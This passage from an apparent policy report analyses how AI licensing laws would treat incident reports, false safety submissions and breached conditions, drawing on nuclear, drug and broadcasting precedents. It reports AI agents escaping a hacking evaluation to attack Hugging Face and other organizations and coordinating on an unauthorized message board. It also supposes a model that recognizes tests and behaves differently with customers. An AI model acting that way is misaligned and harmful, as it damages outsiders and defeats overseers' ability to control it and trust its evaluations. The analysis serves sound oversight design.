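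Two members of Congress introduced the Kill Switch Act partly because of this break-in, but the bill might not cover it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast also noted that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and that OpenAI had not released one of the models.

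The text could also support the opposite answer on both points. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment". A government lawyer could argue that the exercise stopped being red-teaming when the agents reached another company's live servers. OpenAI would reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments.

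On the second point, the requirement to offer technology to third parties is part of the definition of a covered company. A covered technology is defined only by the cost of the computing used to develop it, which must exceed $100 million. OpenAI could be a covered company because of the models it sells, and its unreleased model could be a covered technology because of its computing cost. This reading is plausible, but a court might decide that Congress meant the same system to satisfy both definitions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a secret prototype, was also involved in the attack.

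The exclusion for testing makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, and a duty to report every instance would give the department more reports than it could handle. That reason no longer applies once a test affects someone outside it, so the drafters could limit the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

California's definition has no general exclusion for testing, but nobody reported a death or injury at Hugging Face, so only the category of incident involving deception could apply. OpenAI could not rely on the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, because it had designed this one to elicit hacking. The state would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, not merely escaped, and that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The unauthorized message board would be useful evidence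 if the agents had concealed it from the company.

The break-in most clearly counts as a serious incident under the FRONTIER Act. The Act does not define loss of control, but OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had control of 700 agents that were attacking another company without its permission. The case is less clear in Europe, because the break-in did not obviously cause any of the harms in Article 3(49), and OpenAI could invoke the exemption for testing before release, at least for the unreleased model. The Commission could reply that an attack on live servers is testing in real-world conditions, which the exemption does not cover, even if OpenAI did not intend it.

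If all four definitions applied and OpenAI first had the necessary knowledge on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July under the FRONTIER Act, on 25 July under the EU code's deadline for cyberattacks, and on 4 August in California and under the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act date is open to dispute. If OpenAI already had reason to suspect its own agents from its logs when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the 72 hours would have run out on 19 July, before the company had identified them.

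### Other cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. A week later, Rep. Ted Lieu cited unauthorized hacks by advanced closed-weight models as a reason to pass his bill that year, and his office mentioned Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

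Anthropic's case is harder to classify than OpenAI's. If the models attacked the targets they were instructed to attack, and those targets were real because someone had set up the test badly, Anthropic could argue that the error was human and that it never lost control of the models. But an environment connected to real organizations was not controlled, so these tests fit the Kill Switch Act's definition of red-teaming poorly.

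The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. In the table below, these runs represent events that a tester observes but that affect nobody outside the test. The last two rows are hypothetical and show differences that the real cases do not. All the answers are interpretations of the texts and ignore when each text takes effect.

| Event | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act and code |
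|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Only if they dangerously deceived OpenAI | Yes, loss of control | Disputed, because it began in a test | Disputed, because no listed harm is obvious |
| Anthropic's models in three organizations | Probably not | Unclear, if the models followed instructions | Disputed, because the test was not controlled | Only if the damage was serious |
| Unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's runs | Probably not | Only if one amounted to loss of control | No, structured testing | No, without a listed harm |
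| Outsiders steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Probably not | Arguable; the code has a deadline for it |
| A customer's agent copies patients' records from a public health portal | No, without death or injury | Only if it escaped the customer's control | Yes, if neither developer nor customer intended it | Probably, because data protection is a fundamental right |

The first row contains the main lesson for a licensing law. OpenAI's agents attacked another company on a large scale, and California's reporting law, already in force, may not have required OpenAI to tell the state. Both injury requirements exclude the attack, and the money at stake counts only if it reaches the level of a catastrophe.

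### Why the reporting definition should be the widest

*EU AI Act unpacked #30* (Freshfields, 2025) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems lists early warning as one purpose of reporting. Reports cannot give early warning if an incident counts only after someone is injured. Including too much also does little harm at the reporting stage. A trivial report wastes some staff time at the company and the agency, while an unnecessary review can take weeks and an unnecessary suspension cuts off everyone who depends on the model.

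Three days after an event, a developer often knows that something went wrong but not why. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack appeared 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. If the law required a report only after someone had established the cause, regulators would hear about many incidents too late to examine them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes evidence of an approaching incident as often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost".

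The duty to preserve that evidence should therefore start with the report. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu lists preserving forensic records among the aims of the Kill Switch Act, but the bill requires a company to preserve weights and telemetry (automatic records of what a system did) only after the government issues an emergency order. By then the company might have deleted the logs in the ordinary course of business.

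Using one definition for both reporting and suspension would also give developers a reason to report fewer incidents. On the forms in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, developers are asked to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. If meeting that definition were also a ground for suspension, each report would be a signed statement that the regulator had grounds to suspend. Company lawyers would probably conclude that very few events qualified.

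The definition of an incident that triggers a review can be narrower, because an incident that the regulator foresaw and accepted does not undermine the reasons for granting the license. Suspension requires more than a review confirming that something went wrong, because the review might also find that the developer has fixed it.

### The three levels applied to one case

A license could use these three tests:

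| Level | Test | Proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The model acted on a real system without authorization, tried to evade its controls, had its weights exposed, or may have contributed to serious harm | Reasonable suspicion | Initial report within 72 hours; the developer preserves logs and weights |
| Review | The event casts doubt on a claim in the safety submission or on a required safeguard, or it caused serious harm | Facts that support the doubt | The regulator reexamines the affected part of the license within 30 days |
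| Suspension | Continuing the activity would leave a serious danger that a narrower condition cannot control | A written finding based on the evidence at the time | The affected activity stops until the developer passes a stated test |

Suppose OpenAI had held such a license in July 2026, covering both its internal use of models and its sales, and had stated in its safety submission that agents in hacking evaluations could not reach the internet.

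OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, counting from the day it identified its agents. The first report could have been short, covering the dates, the models, the systems affected and what the company had done to contain the agents. The regulator would then have opened a review, without needing to know how the agents got out, because the break-in contradicted the claim about isolation.

The regulator would have had to decide separately whether to suspend internal evaluations and whether to suspend sales. The case for stopping large hacking evaluations was strong, because the isolation had failed and a repeat could have hit another company. The regulator could have allowed them to resume once outside specialists had tried and failed to break out of the repaired environment. The case for stopping sales of GPT-5.6 Sol was weaker and would have depended on whether the customer version, with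 its safeguards on, also attacked outsiders without being told to. If a quick test had found no sign of this, sales could have continued during the review.

METR's findings in August would have led the regulator to review the same license again. Tests of a single agent might miss the danger of messages among 1,200 agents, so the regulator could have added a condition limiting how many agents may communicate without monitoring. The EU code allows for information that arrives in stages like this by requiring updates every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include the chain of events and the root cause, which the American forms do not cover.

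If a firewall had stopped the agents on 11 July, OpenAI would still have had to report the attempt, and the regulator might have opened a review to find out why so many agents had joined in. But the regulator would have had no reason to suspend anything, because the safeguard had worked.

A regulator would still need an emergency power alongside the three tests. It should not have to wait for a report before acting on an imminent risk of mass casualties, which is the threshold in several of the bills.

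### Who caused it

Several parties can contribute to one incident. In a case like Anthropic's, the model carried out the attack, the developer decided to run the test, and whoever set up the network left a way out. If an outside contractor set up the network, the developer would blame the contractor. In ordinary use, a customer may have given the model a reckless instruction or deliberately used it to commit a crime.

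New York's act allows a large developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Article 3(49) is broader because it covers harm that an incident leads to indirectly.

The Kill Switch Act is ambiguous on deliberate misuse. It covers harmful conduct that is "unintended by a developer or operator". If a criminal instructs an agent to shut down a hospital's computers, the criminal intends the harm but the developer does not. The Act's coverage of this incident depends on whether the criminal is an operator and on how a court reads "or".

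A licensing regime can use different tests of causation for different purposes. Developers should have to report an incident if their model was involved, since they may not know who was at fault. In a review, the regulator should ask whether something under the developer's control made the incident possible or worse. When considering suspension, the regulator should ask whether stopping the licensed activity would reduce the danger. Blame matters less here than in a lawsuit for damages.

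In the contractor's case, the regulator might bar the developer from using that contractor, or require an independent check of every test network before a run. Suspending sales of the model would penalize customers for an error that has nothing to do with them. But the developer should not escape review by hiring someone else, because it chose the contractor and supplied the model. If the same mistake could happen with the next contractor, the developer's procedures are at fault.

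Criminal misuse can also reveal a weakness that the developer could fix. If fifty customers evade the filters with the same prompt in a week, that suggests the safeguard has stopped working, even though each customer is responsible for what he did. A case where one customer spends months evading the filters may reveal little.

### Many small events

The state laws share the FRONTIER Act's single-incident rule, which leaves out a long series of small losses. The Kill Switch Act does not use the phrase "single incident" for its $100 million threshold, but it refers to "an occurrence" of harmful conduct, and a company would argue that this means one event.

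A licensing regulator could deal with this by counting incidents. The license might require a review if the developer reports three incidents with the same cause in one quarter, however minor each was. The common cause matters because three unrelated software errors are less worrying than three failures of the same monitoring system.

Incidents will sometimes cluster by chance. If incidents of a certain type happen independently and average one per quarter, three or more will occur in about 8 percent of quarters. That rate of false alarms is acceptable for a review but too high for an automatic suspension, since a developer whose safety had not changed would expect to lose its license temporarily about once every three years.

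A fixed count also treats developers of different sizes unequally. A company whose agents carry out 100 million tasks per month can have more incidents than one whose agents carry out a million, even if its agents are safer. The regulator should therefore also look at incidents per task, but it should keep the count, because a large company with a low rate may still be doing more harm in total.

### When penalties discourage reports

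The strongest practical objection to using incidents as grounds for suspension is that companies will stop reporting them. Companies are the first to learn of most internal events, and may be the only ones who ever do.

A simple calculation makes the problem clearer. Let *L* be what a suspension would cost the developer, *r* the chance that a reported incident leads to one, *p* the chance that a concealed incident comes out, and *F* the fine for concealing it. Suppose that a regulator always suspends a developer that it catches concealing an incident. A developer that cares only about money will report if

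*rL* < *p*(*L* + *F*).

Suppose that a suspension would cost $300 million, the fine is $1 million, and a concealed incident has a 30 percent chance of coming out. If every reported incident leads to suspension, reporting costs $300 million and concealment has an expected cost of about $90 million, so the developer will conceal the incident. If only one report in ten leads to suspension, reporting has an expected cost of $30 million, and the developer will report.

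Raising the fine is a poor substitute. In the first case, the fine would have to reach $700 million before reporting cost less than not reporting. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. All frontier developers there must report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. The Kill Switch Act's fines of up to $2 million per day would take at least 350 days to reach $700 million.

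The calculation leaves out reputation, conscience and the risk that employees will talk, all of which favor reporting. It also assumes the company knows the probabilities. But it suggests that separating reports from suspensions can encourage honest reporting more than any plausible fine.

Existing laws already contain parts of this separation. According to act legal, the European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal compares this with European data-breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. In the Kill Switch Act, voluntary disclosure of a violation is one of the factors the department must consider when it sets a fine.

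A licensing law could waive fines for an incident that a developer reports promptly and accurately but still impose the measures that safety requires, as with a developer's own discovery of a dangerous capability. Full immunity would let a company report a dangerous practice and then continue it.

Regulators can also make concealment harder by using reports from victims, who are a valuable independent source. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents. California and New York let members of the public report incidents, but they and the FRONTIER Act require officials to review only developers' reports. A licensing law could require officials to review reports from any organization whose systems were affected.

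OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in July even though California's definition probably did not require them to. This is only mildly encouraging, because neither company had a license to lose, the victim of OpenAI's incident had already made it public, and any companies that stayed silent are missing from the comparison.

### Reading the incident records

Outsiders will see little of what developers report. Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York will follow a year later with anonymized totals.

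An incident rate requires a count of runs as well as incidents. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in 122 runs, or about 16 per 100 runs. Calculating a rate for the break-in at Hugging Face would require the number of similar evaluations that ended without incident. The institute's rate comes from its own tests and may be far from the rate in ordinary use.

A rise in reported incidents may mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that a company has started to read its logs more carefully. Anthropic's incidents went back to April but became public at the end of July, so a June count of known incidents would have missed them. A company with no reported incidents may simply have worse monitoring. Regulators could partly correct for differences in use and monitoring by requiring developers to report how many tasks their models performed and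 what share of the logs someone checked.

A clean record also doesn't rule out rare disasters. If a model completes 1,000 independent runs without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent per run, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Across a million runs, that would be about 3,000 incidents. Even this calculation is of little use for the gravest harms, because the first incident may be the catastrophe. A model that could help someone make a new pathogen might have a clean record until somebody tried, so a regulator has to rely on capability tests for that danger.

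## False or incomplete safety submissions in court and agency decisions

A regulator that relies on a developer to report incidents relies on it even more when granting the license, because most of the evidence comes from the developer's safety submission. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act makes a "material false statement" a ground for revocation, and broadcasting and drug laws have similar provisions. Courts and agencies have had to decide whether the company must have intended to deceive, whether the falsehood must be important, whether silence counts, and whether the truth had to be capable of changing the decision.

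### The fault at North Anna

The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) wanted to build four reactors at North Anna, in Virginia. In 1970 a local geology professor told the company's engineer at the site that there was serious faulting in the rock. The engineer did not see why this mattered and did not tell his superiors, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975). In April 1973, about a week after it began its own study of the fault, VEPCO issued a safety report stating that faulting at the site was "neither known nor is it suspected".

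The North Anna Environmental Coalition, a citizens' group, exposed the omission that August. Investigators confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors. The regulator decided in 1974 that the fault was inactive and harmless, and in *North Anna Envtl. Coalition v. NRC* (1976) the D.C. Circuit upheld a ruling that the plant's design did not need to change.

A licensing board at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) had made 12 material false statements, and fined it $60,000. After further review, the NRC reduced this to seven statements and $32,500. The Fourth Circuit upheld the smaller penalty in *Virginia Electric & Power Co. v. NRC* (1978), which remains the most useful decision for anyone drafting an AI license.

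### Intent to deceive

All the parties agreed that VEPCO had believed its statements. The NRC held the company responsible anyway, and the Fourth Circuit accepted this reading of the law as consistent with the agency's duty to protect public health and safety. The licensing board had reasoned that a penalty cannot deter an innocent mistake but can make a company try harder to check its statements. The board also treated the site engineer's knowledge as the company's, because otherwise VEPCO could have escaped responsibility when bad news never reached its managers.

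The NRC later softened its language but kept the duty to submit accurate information. Under *Completeness and accuracy of information* (NRC, 1987; 10 CFR 50.9), what a company submits must be "complete and accurate in all material respects", whatever the company believed. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987) gives the Commission's reasons for no longer calling honest mistakes "material false statements". Most people understood that phrase as an accusation of lying, and the Commission thought fear of the label might make companies withhold information. It therefore reserved the phrase for egregious cases involving intent or reckless indifference. A few commenters objected that the harsher label gave companies more reason to be careful.

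Drug regulators also act on honest errors, but more leniently than on fraud. Manufacturers asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to prove intent before it paused its review of an application and checked the data. The agency refused in its *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), because "sloppiness and inadvertent errors" can also make data unreliable. But if an application it has already approved contains an inadvertent error, the FDA decides case by case whether to withdraw approval, and may let the company correct the application. This distinction is sensible because, although an invented number and a mistyped one are equally useless, a person who invented one number is more likely to have invented others.

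### Silence

Silence is not literally a statement, so the NRC had to stretch the words of section 186 to cover omissions. It reasoned that those words had to give it access to full information, and that silence on "issues of major importance to licensing decisions" therefore counted. VEPCO's omissions included reports from its own geology consultant. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, a set of staff procedures, avoids this problem by defining an untrue statement of material fact to include an omission.

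Neither agency expects a company to report everything it knows. The 1987 nuclear rule requires a licensee to volunteer, within two working days, information with a significant implication for public health and safety, but the licensee breaks this part of the rule only if it has "identified" the information as significant. Some commenters had warned that without this limit, cautious companies would overwhelm the agency with paperwork. The Commission answered that companies had to report what they had recognized as important but did not have to guess what officials would consider important.

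The drawback is that a company can avoid the duty by not analyzing its data. Chilk notes that the agency can infer recognition from objective signs. At an AI company, such a sign might be an urgent meeting about a test result or an order to rerun the test.

### Materiality

The NRC treated information as material if a reasonable member of its staff should consider it in doing the job. The Coalition wanted the test to be what an ordinary reasonable citizen would consider important. The choice would matter for AI, because the public might be alarmed by a chatbot's threatening remark that has little significance to an expert. The public might also see a smaller token budget as a technicality, even though it could make an expert distrust the whole result. Experts have to use safety submissions, so their view is the better test.

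When the deception is deliberate, a regulator may not need to show that it was material. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. WOKO, Inc.* (1946). For about 12 years, a radio station in Albany, New York, hid that a vice president of the Columbia network and his family owned 24 percent of its shares. He had obtained them by promising, among other things, to help the station join the network. The station named false shareholders in its filings, and its general manager gave false testimony, so that the vice president's colleagues at Columbia would not find out.

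The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to renew the license, though it had not found that the hidden ownership was important or that knowing about it would have changed its decision on any application. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, writing that the "fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed". Stockholders with slightly more than half the shares may have known nothing about the concealment, but the Court held that their innocence did not protect the company.

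WOKO is narrower than that quotation suggests. The case involved years of deliberate falsehood, and the FCC refused to renew the license, which the Court did not regard as a penalty. The Court held only that the FCC was allowed to refuse, and added that the agency might have been justified in forgiving a station with a good record of service. Later cases extended the principle. In *Independent Broadcasting Co v. Federal Communications Commission*, the court applied it to facts that the FCC had learned only after granting a construction permit. In *Broadcasting Service Organization, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the court wrote that reckless or negligent falsehoods would also have justified refusing renewal, but that remark carries less weight because the falsehoods in the case were willful.

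The FDA's experience supports the reasoning in WOKO. By July 1991, investigators had found that eleven generic drug companies had falsified data in their applications, according to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). When the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, it usually went on to find them in others. False data in a minor study are therefore some evidence that the firm's major studies may be unreliable too. The FDA ordinarily wants a company to withdraw an application that contains fraudulent data and file a new one, even if the data come from a study that was not pivotal. A senior executive should certify that the new application is true.

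If an AI developer invented the result of a harmless mathematics test, a regulator could reasonably question its hacking test results too. The regulator would have much less reason to do so if the developer had miscopied the mathematics score.

### Effect on the decision

The fault at North Anna was harmless, so VEPCO could have disclosed it and still built the plant. The licensing board nevertheless held that a statement was material if a staff member "would, or should, consider it in reaching a conclusion", and rejected the argument that officials must have relied on it. If a harmless outcome were a defense, companies could hide bad results and hope nothing came of them.

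The outcome did affect the sanction. The board decided not to suspend or revoke VEPCO's construction permits because the fault was inactive, the public would need the electricity, and VEPCO had not set out to break the law. Environmental Law Reporter considered these reasons weak because the regulator had lost its chance to judge the danger early. It suggested a temporary suspension, and suspected that the real reason was the $600 million VEPCO had already invested at the site. The final fine was about 0.005 percent of that sum. The Justice Department also investigated the company, according to the watchdog group POGO, but a May 1977 memorandum recommended against prosecution. In 1979 the NRC denied the Coalition's request to revoke the plant's operating licenses (NRC 1979).

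A regulator would face the same pressure with a frontier model that had cost billions to train and had millions of users. Revoking the license over false statements would be harder than writing a rule in advance that allows it.

Under its 1987 enforcement policy, the NRC grades violations by their effect on its decisions. An error goes into the second-highest category if accurate information would probably have led to regulatory action, and one category lower if it would have led to substantial further inquiry. If the company finds and corrects an error before the NRC relies on the information, the NRC generally takes no action.

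### False-statement clauses for AI

None of the AI texts in the table requires proof that the truth would have changed a decision, but they differ on the other questions.

| Text | Intent | Materiality | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC rule, 1987 | Not required | Required | Counts if it makes a submission incomplete |
| California's S.B. 53 | Not required, but reasonable good faith is a defense | Required | Counts if it makes a statement misleading |
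| FRONTIER Act, published report | Knowledge required | Not required | Counts if it creates a false impression |
| FRONTIER Act, report after an outside assessment | Not mentioned | Required | Counts |
| EU AI Act, answers to information requests | Intent or negligence | Not mentioned | Counts if it makes an answer incomplete |

California's defense does not protect a developer whose belief was sincere but unreasonable. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act is more lenient about what developers tell the public, because it forbids only knowing falsehoods in published reports. VEPCO would not have violated that clause, because it believed what it wrote.

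The bill is stricter about the report that the largest developers must send to the Commerce Department after an outside evaluator has assessed them. A developer can be fined for a "material misrepresentation or omission" in that report, and the clause does not mention whether the developer knew of it. The same section forbids evaluators only from "knowingly" making one, so a court would probably treat the difference as deliberate. The developer could still argue that misrepresentation implies knowledge.

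This stricter clause may not cover the raw test results, because the report consists mainly of the developer's safety framework and a summary of the evaluator's findings. Developers must give evaluators the records they reasonably need "upon request", but an evaluator cannot request records of a test it doesn't know about. The European Commission has a similar problem under the EU's AI Act. It can demand information from a model's provider under Article 91 and fine the provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer under Article 101, but it still has to know what to ask.

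### An honest test that missed a capability

The Fourth Circuit also upheld the NRC's decision to clear VEPCO of 12 charges. Two of them concerned a consultant's opinion that was sincerely held and based on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent. This distinction between facts and well-founded opinions is the best guide to judging weak elicitation, where a developer's tests fail to bring out a model's full capabilities.

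In the earlier example, the developer reported that its model broke into 8 percent of the test networks, and researchers using better scaffolding later got the model into 30 percent. The developer's statement is still true, so the regulator would have to act on the separate ground of a newly discovered capability.

If the developer instead wrote that the model "cannot" break into such networks, it was giving an opinion, and its defense would depend on how well it had tested the model. A developer that tested without tools its customers already used would struggle to show that its investigation was adequate. The submission should therefore separate measured results from the developer's conclusions, so that the regulator can hold the developer responsible for each under the right standard.

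### Results left out

Evaluation teams run many tests that crash, use the wrong settings or become obsolete within days. A submission describing all of them would be unreadable, but a developer that chooses which to describe can mislead a regulator without stating anything false.

It can even do so by accident. Engineers tend to look for errors when a score is alarmingly high and to accept a score that is reassuringly low. If they discard every run in which they find an error, they will remove more high scores than low ones, even though each decision may be reasonable by itself. A reviewer who sees only the remaining runs cannot detect this.

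A license could require an index of every completed run that measured a capability covered by the safety argument. For each run, the developer would give the date, checkpoint, harness, score and any reason for excluding it, and would keep the logs in case the regulator asked for them. The index would be short enough to read, and the regulator could prove that an entry was missing much more easily than it could prove a vague failure to be candid.

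### A model that recognizes a test

Suppose a model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test because it recognizes the test, but grants some of the same requests from customers. The developer would be reporting the test result accurately but would be wrong to conclude from it that the model will refuse customers.

VEPCO was responsible for what its engineer knew, but a court is unlikely to treat a model as an employee whose knowledge is attributed to the company. The logs are a better basis for holding the developer responsible. If the logs from 60 of the runs contain written reasoning that the request looks like a test, the developer had evidence against its own conclusion. An employee who read those passages and did not pass them on would be in much the same position as the engineer at North Anna.

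It is less clear what should happen if nobody read the logs. In VEPCO, the engineer had at least heard the professor's warning, so holding a developer responsible for unread logs would go further than that case. A license could remove the doubt by requiring the developer to search for signs that the model recognized the test and to report how often it found them. A submission made without that search would then be incomplete, even if the developer didn't know that the model had recognized the test.

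### A submission that goes out of date

A safety argument that was true when submitted can become false within months. The nuclear rule's two-day notice requirement covers part of this problem, but it depends on the company recognizing that new information is significant.

The FRONTIER Act gives the main duty to correct inaccurate submissions to the outside evaluators of the largest developers. The evaluator's seven-day report also covers anything a developer told the Commerce Department in an earlier post-assessment report that "is no longer accurate or is materially misleading". Large developers must send the department summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months. The bill sets no such schedule for a released model that the developer has not changed, although evaluators must assess the largest developers at least every six months.

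A license could instead require the developer to send a short notice within, say, five working days of completing a test that contradicted a number or conclusion in the submission, even if it suspected an error in the test. The developer could then take a month to check the result. As with incident reports, a notice should not count as an admission, since developers would otherwise put off finishing tests that might go badly. The regulator could still restrict the model if the new result showed that it was dangerous.

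### One omitted result under two rules

Suppose the developer in the network example left one result out of its January submission. The submission reported that the model broke into 8 percent of 200 networks, against a limit of 25 percent. In December, one of the developer's engineers had tried an experimental harness on 40 of those networks, and the model had broken into 14, or 35 percent. She suspected the harness had leaked passwords to the model and said so in a team chat, but did not follow up. Nobody told the people writing the submission.

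In March a former employee tells the regulator about the December run. The developer repairs the harness and tests all 200 networks. The model breaks into 18 of them, or 9 percent, so the leak had caused the high score.

| Question | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer intend to deceive? | Irrelevant; the company is responsible for what the engineer knew | No, so the ground fails |
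| Was the result material? | Yes, because a reviewer should have considered a score above the limit | Yes |
| Does silence count? | Yes | No, and every sentence in the submission was true |
| Would the truth have changed the decision? | Irrelevant | No, because a rerun would have cleared the model |
| May the regulator act? | Yes | No |

The December result corresponds to the inactive fault. Under the strict rule, the regulator could act but would not have to suspend the license. A modest fine and an order to index all future runs would probably be enough.

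Suppose the repaired harness had produced 62 successes, or 31 percent. The lenient rule would still not treat the omission as a ground for suspending or revoking the license, but the regulator could restrict the model because of the newly discovered capability. Once someone had found the problem, either rule would protect the public equally well. But in December, the strict rule would have given the developer a good reason to repair the harness and rerun the test, while the lenient rule would have made it legally safer to leave the result alone.

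The lenient rule would work worst if a manager had read the chat and deleted the result from the draft submission. The omission would be deliberate, but the ground would still fail because silence does not count under that rule and the rerun cleared the model. Under the reasoning in WOKO, the regulator could treat the deletion itself as a reason to distrust the company.

### How strict the rule should be

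The main argument for strictness is that the regulator cannot see most of what happens inside a developer. Outsiders alerted the regulator to the North Anna fault, and the generic drug scandal emerged from investigations that a House subcommittee began in 1988. The decided cases are good evidence of how courts and agencies have interpreted the wording of these laws, but not of how often companies submit false information, because undiscovered falsehoods produce no cases. Even the findings about the eleven drug companies cannot be used to estimate a rate, since investigators were looking where they already suspected fraud.

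The argument against strictness is that developers would protect themselves by disclosing too much. A developer could send the regulator 50,000 pages of logs and later point out that the damaging result was among them. Software can search such a file faster than anyone could search paper in 1987, but a reviewer still has to decide which results matter. The index of runs would help, and the developer should also have to describe, in a few pages at the front, the results that most weaken its safety argument. A result that appeared only in the appendix would then count as omitted.

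A rule can be strict about what counts as a violation and more lenient about the consequences. The regulator should be able to demand a correction of any material error or omission, even an honest one. It should suspend the affected activity when the true facts do not adequately support the approval, and keep revocation mainly for deliberate deception or repeated recklessness. The regulator will sometimes need to make exceptions. The FDA lets its managers consider a product's importance to public health before they remove it from the market, and an AI regulator might similarly let hospitals or network defenders keep using a model while it investigates.

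After a deliberate deception, the regulator also needs a reason to believe the developer's next submission. The FDA ordinarily expects a company to remove the people involved from any authority over regulated matters and to hire outside consultants to search for other falsehoods. The consultants send their reports to the agency and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit them first.

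## Breached conditions: which breaches count and when they may be cured

A developer can describe its model accurately to the regulator and still breach the conditions of its license. These might include monitoring for misuse, securing the weights, reporting incidents within 72 hours and asking permission before using a new model internally. Any company with dozens of such duties will break some of them, mostly in small ways. If every breach put the license at risk, the regulator could threaten any developer at any time, so the law has to specify which breaches are grounds for suspension or revocation and which ones the developer may fix before the regulator acts.

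### Notice and a second chance

Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code sets the default rule for withdrawing, suspending, revoking or annulling any federal license. Before starting proceedings, the agency must give the licensee written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action, and an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance". A licensee demonstrates compliance by showing that the agency is wrong or that the fault is already fixed, and achieves compliance by fixing it. The agency can skip both steps if the breach was willful or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

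The rule would cover a frontier AI license whatever Congress called it, because title 5 defines a license as the whole or part of any permit, certificate, approval or other form of permission. Since part of a permit counts, an order that removes one permitted use probably needs a warning too. Fines are not among the actions the rule lists. Congress could set a different rule for AI, but section 559 requires it to do so expressly.

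Some of the clearest decisions concern ranchers, whose permits to graze animals in national forests count as licenses. In September 1996 the Forest Service sent an Idaho sheep rancher a letter that listed his violations, proposed to cancel his whole permit and gave him about a month to object. He later had two internal appeals and a hearing. In *Anchustegui v. Department of Agriculture* (2001), Judge Harlington Wood held for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that the cancellation was invalid because the letter had opened the proceedings before the rancher had a chance to comply. The agency had also penalized him in 1985, 1989 and 1993, but this did not change the result. An AI regulator would therefore have to warn a licensee and give it a chance to comply before proposing a sanction.

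On 25 July 2005 the Forest Service warned Kenneth Buckingham, a Nevada cattle rancher, to remove his cattle from a closed pasture within two days. Inspectors found cattle there in August and repeatedly in September, and the agency canceled his permit in November. Buckingham argued that each new violation entitled him to a new chance to comply. In *Buckingham v. Secretary of the U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2010), Judge Milan Smith disagreed, writing that the law gives "a second chance, not a third, fourth, and fifth chance".

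The Buckingham decision also shows that the chance to comply can be short. The statute sets no minimum, and the court thought a rancher could move cattle in a few days or less. By contrast, *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule of the federal firearms and explosives bureau (ATF), gives a licensee 15 days to respond to a notice.

### Willful breaches

Under the broader reading of willfulness, a licensee can act willfully without a bad motive. A decision published by the CFTC (1975), the US futures regulator, quotes an appeals court's test, which covers anyone who intentionally does a prohibited act "irrespective of evil motive or reliance on erroneous advice" or who carelessly disregards the law. An engineer who turned off misuse monitoring to save computing costs would meet this test even if a company lawyer had told her it was allowed. In *Finer Foods Sales Co., Inc. v. Block*, a court agreed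 that a produce dealer's violations were willful, so the Agriculture Department did not have to give the dealer a chance to comply.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers several mid-Atlantic states, makes willfulness harder to prove. In *Capital Produce Company Incorporated v. United States*, the Agriculture Department had given the dealer no warning, so it had to show that the violation was willful. The court applied the standard from its earlier decision in *Hutto Stockyard Inc v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1990), which requires an intentional misdeed or neglect of a known duty so gross that it amounts to one. The two readings could produce different answers if an engineer forgot to restart the monitor after an update. An AI statute should choose one, because otherwise the developer's right to a second chance could depend on which court hears the case.

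The regulator must also make the finding of willfulness itself. In Anchustegui's case, government lawyers argued on appeal that his violations were willful, but the court rejected the argument because the Forest Service had not made that finding and the record did not establish it. If an agency proves one willful violation, it may not matter that the others were innocent. USDA's *In re Big Bear Farm*, a decision about an animal exhibitor, treats a single willful violation as enough for suspension or revocation.

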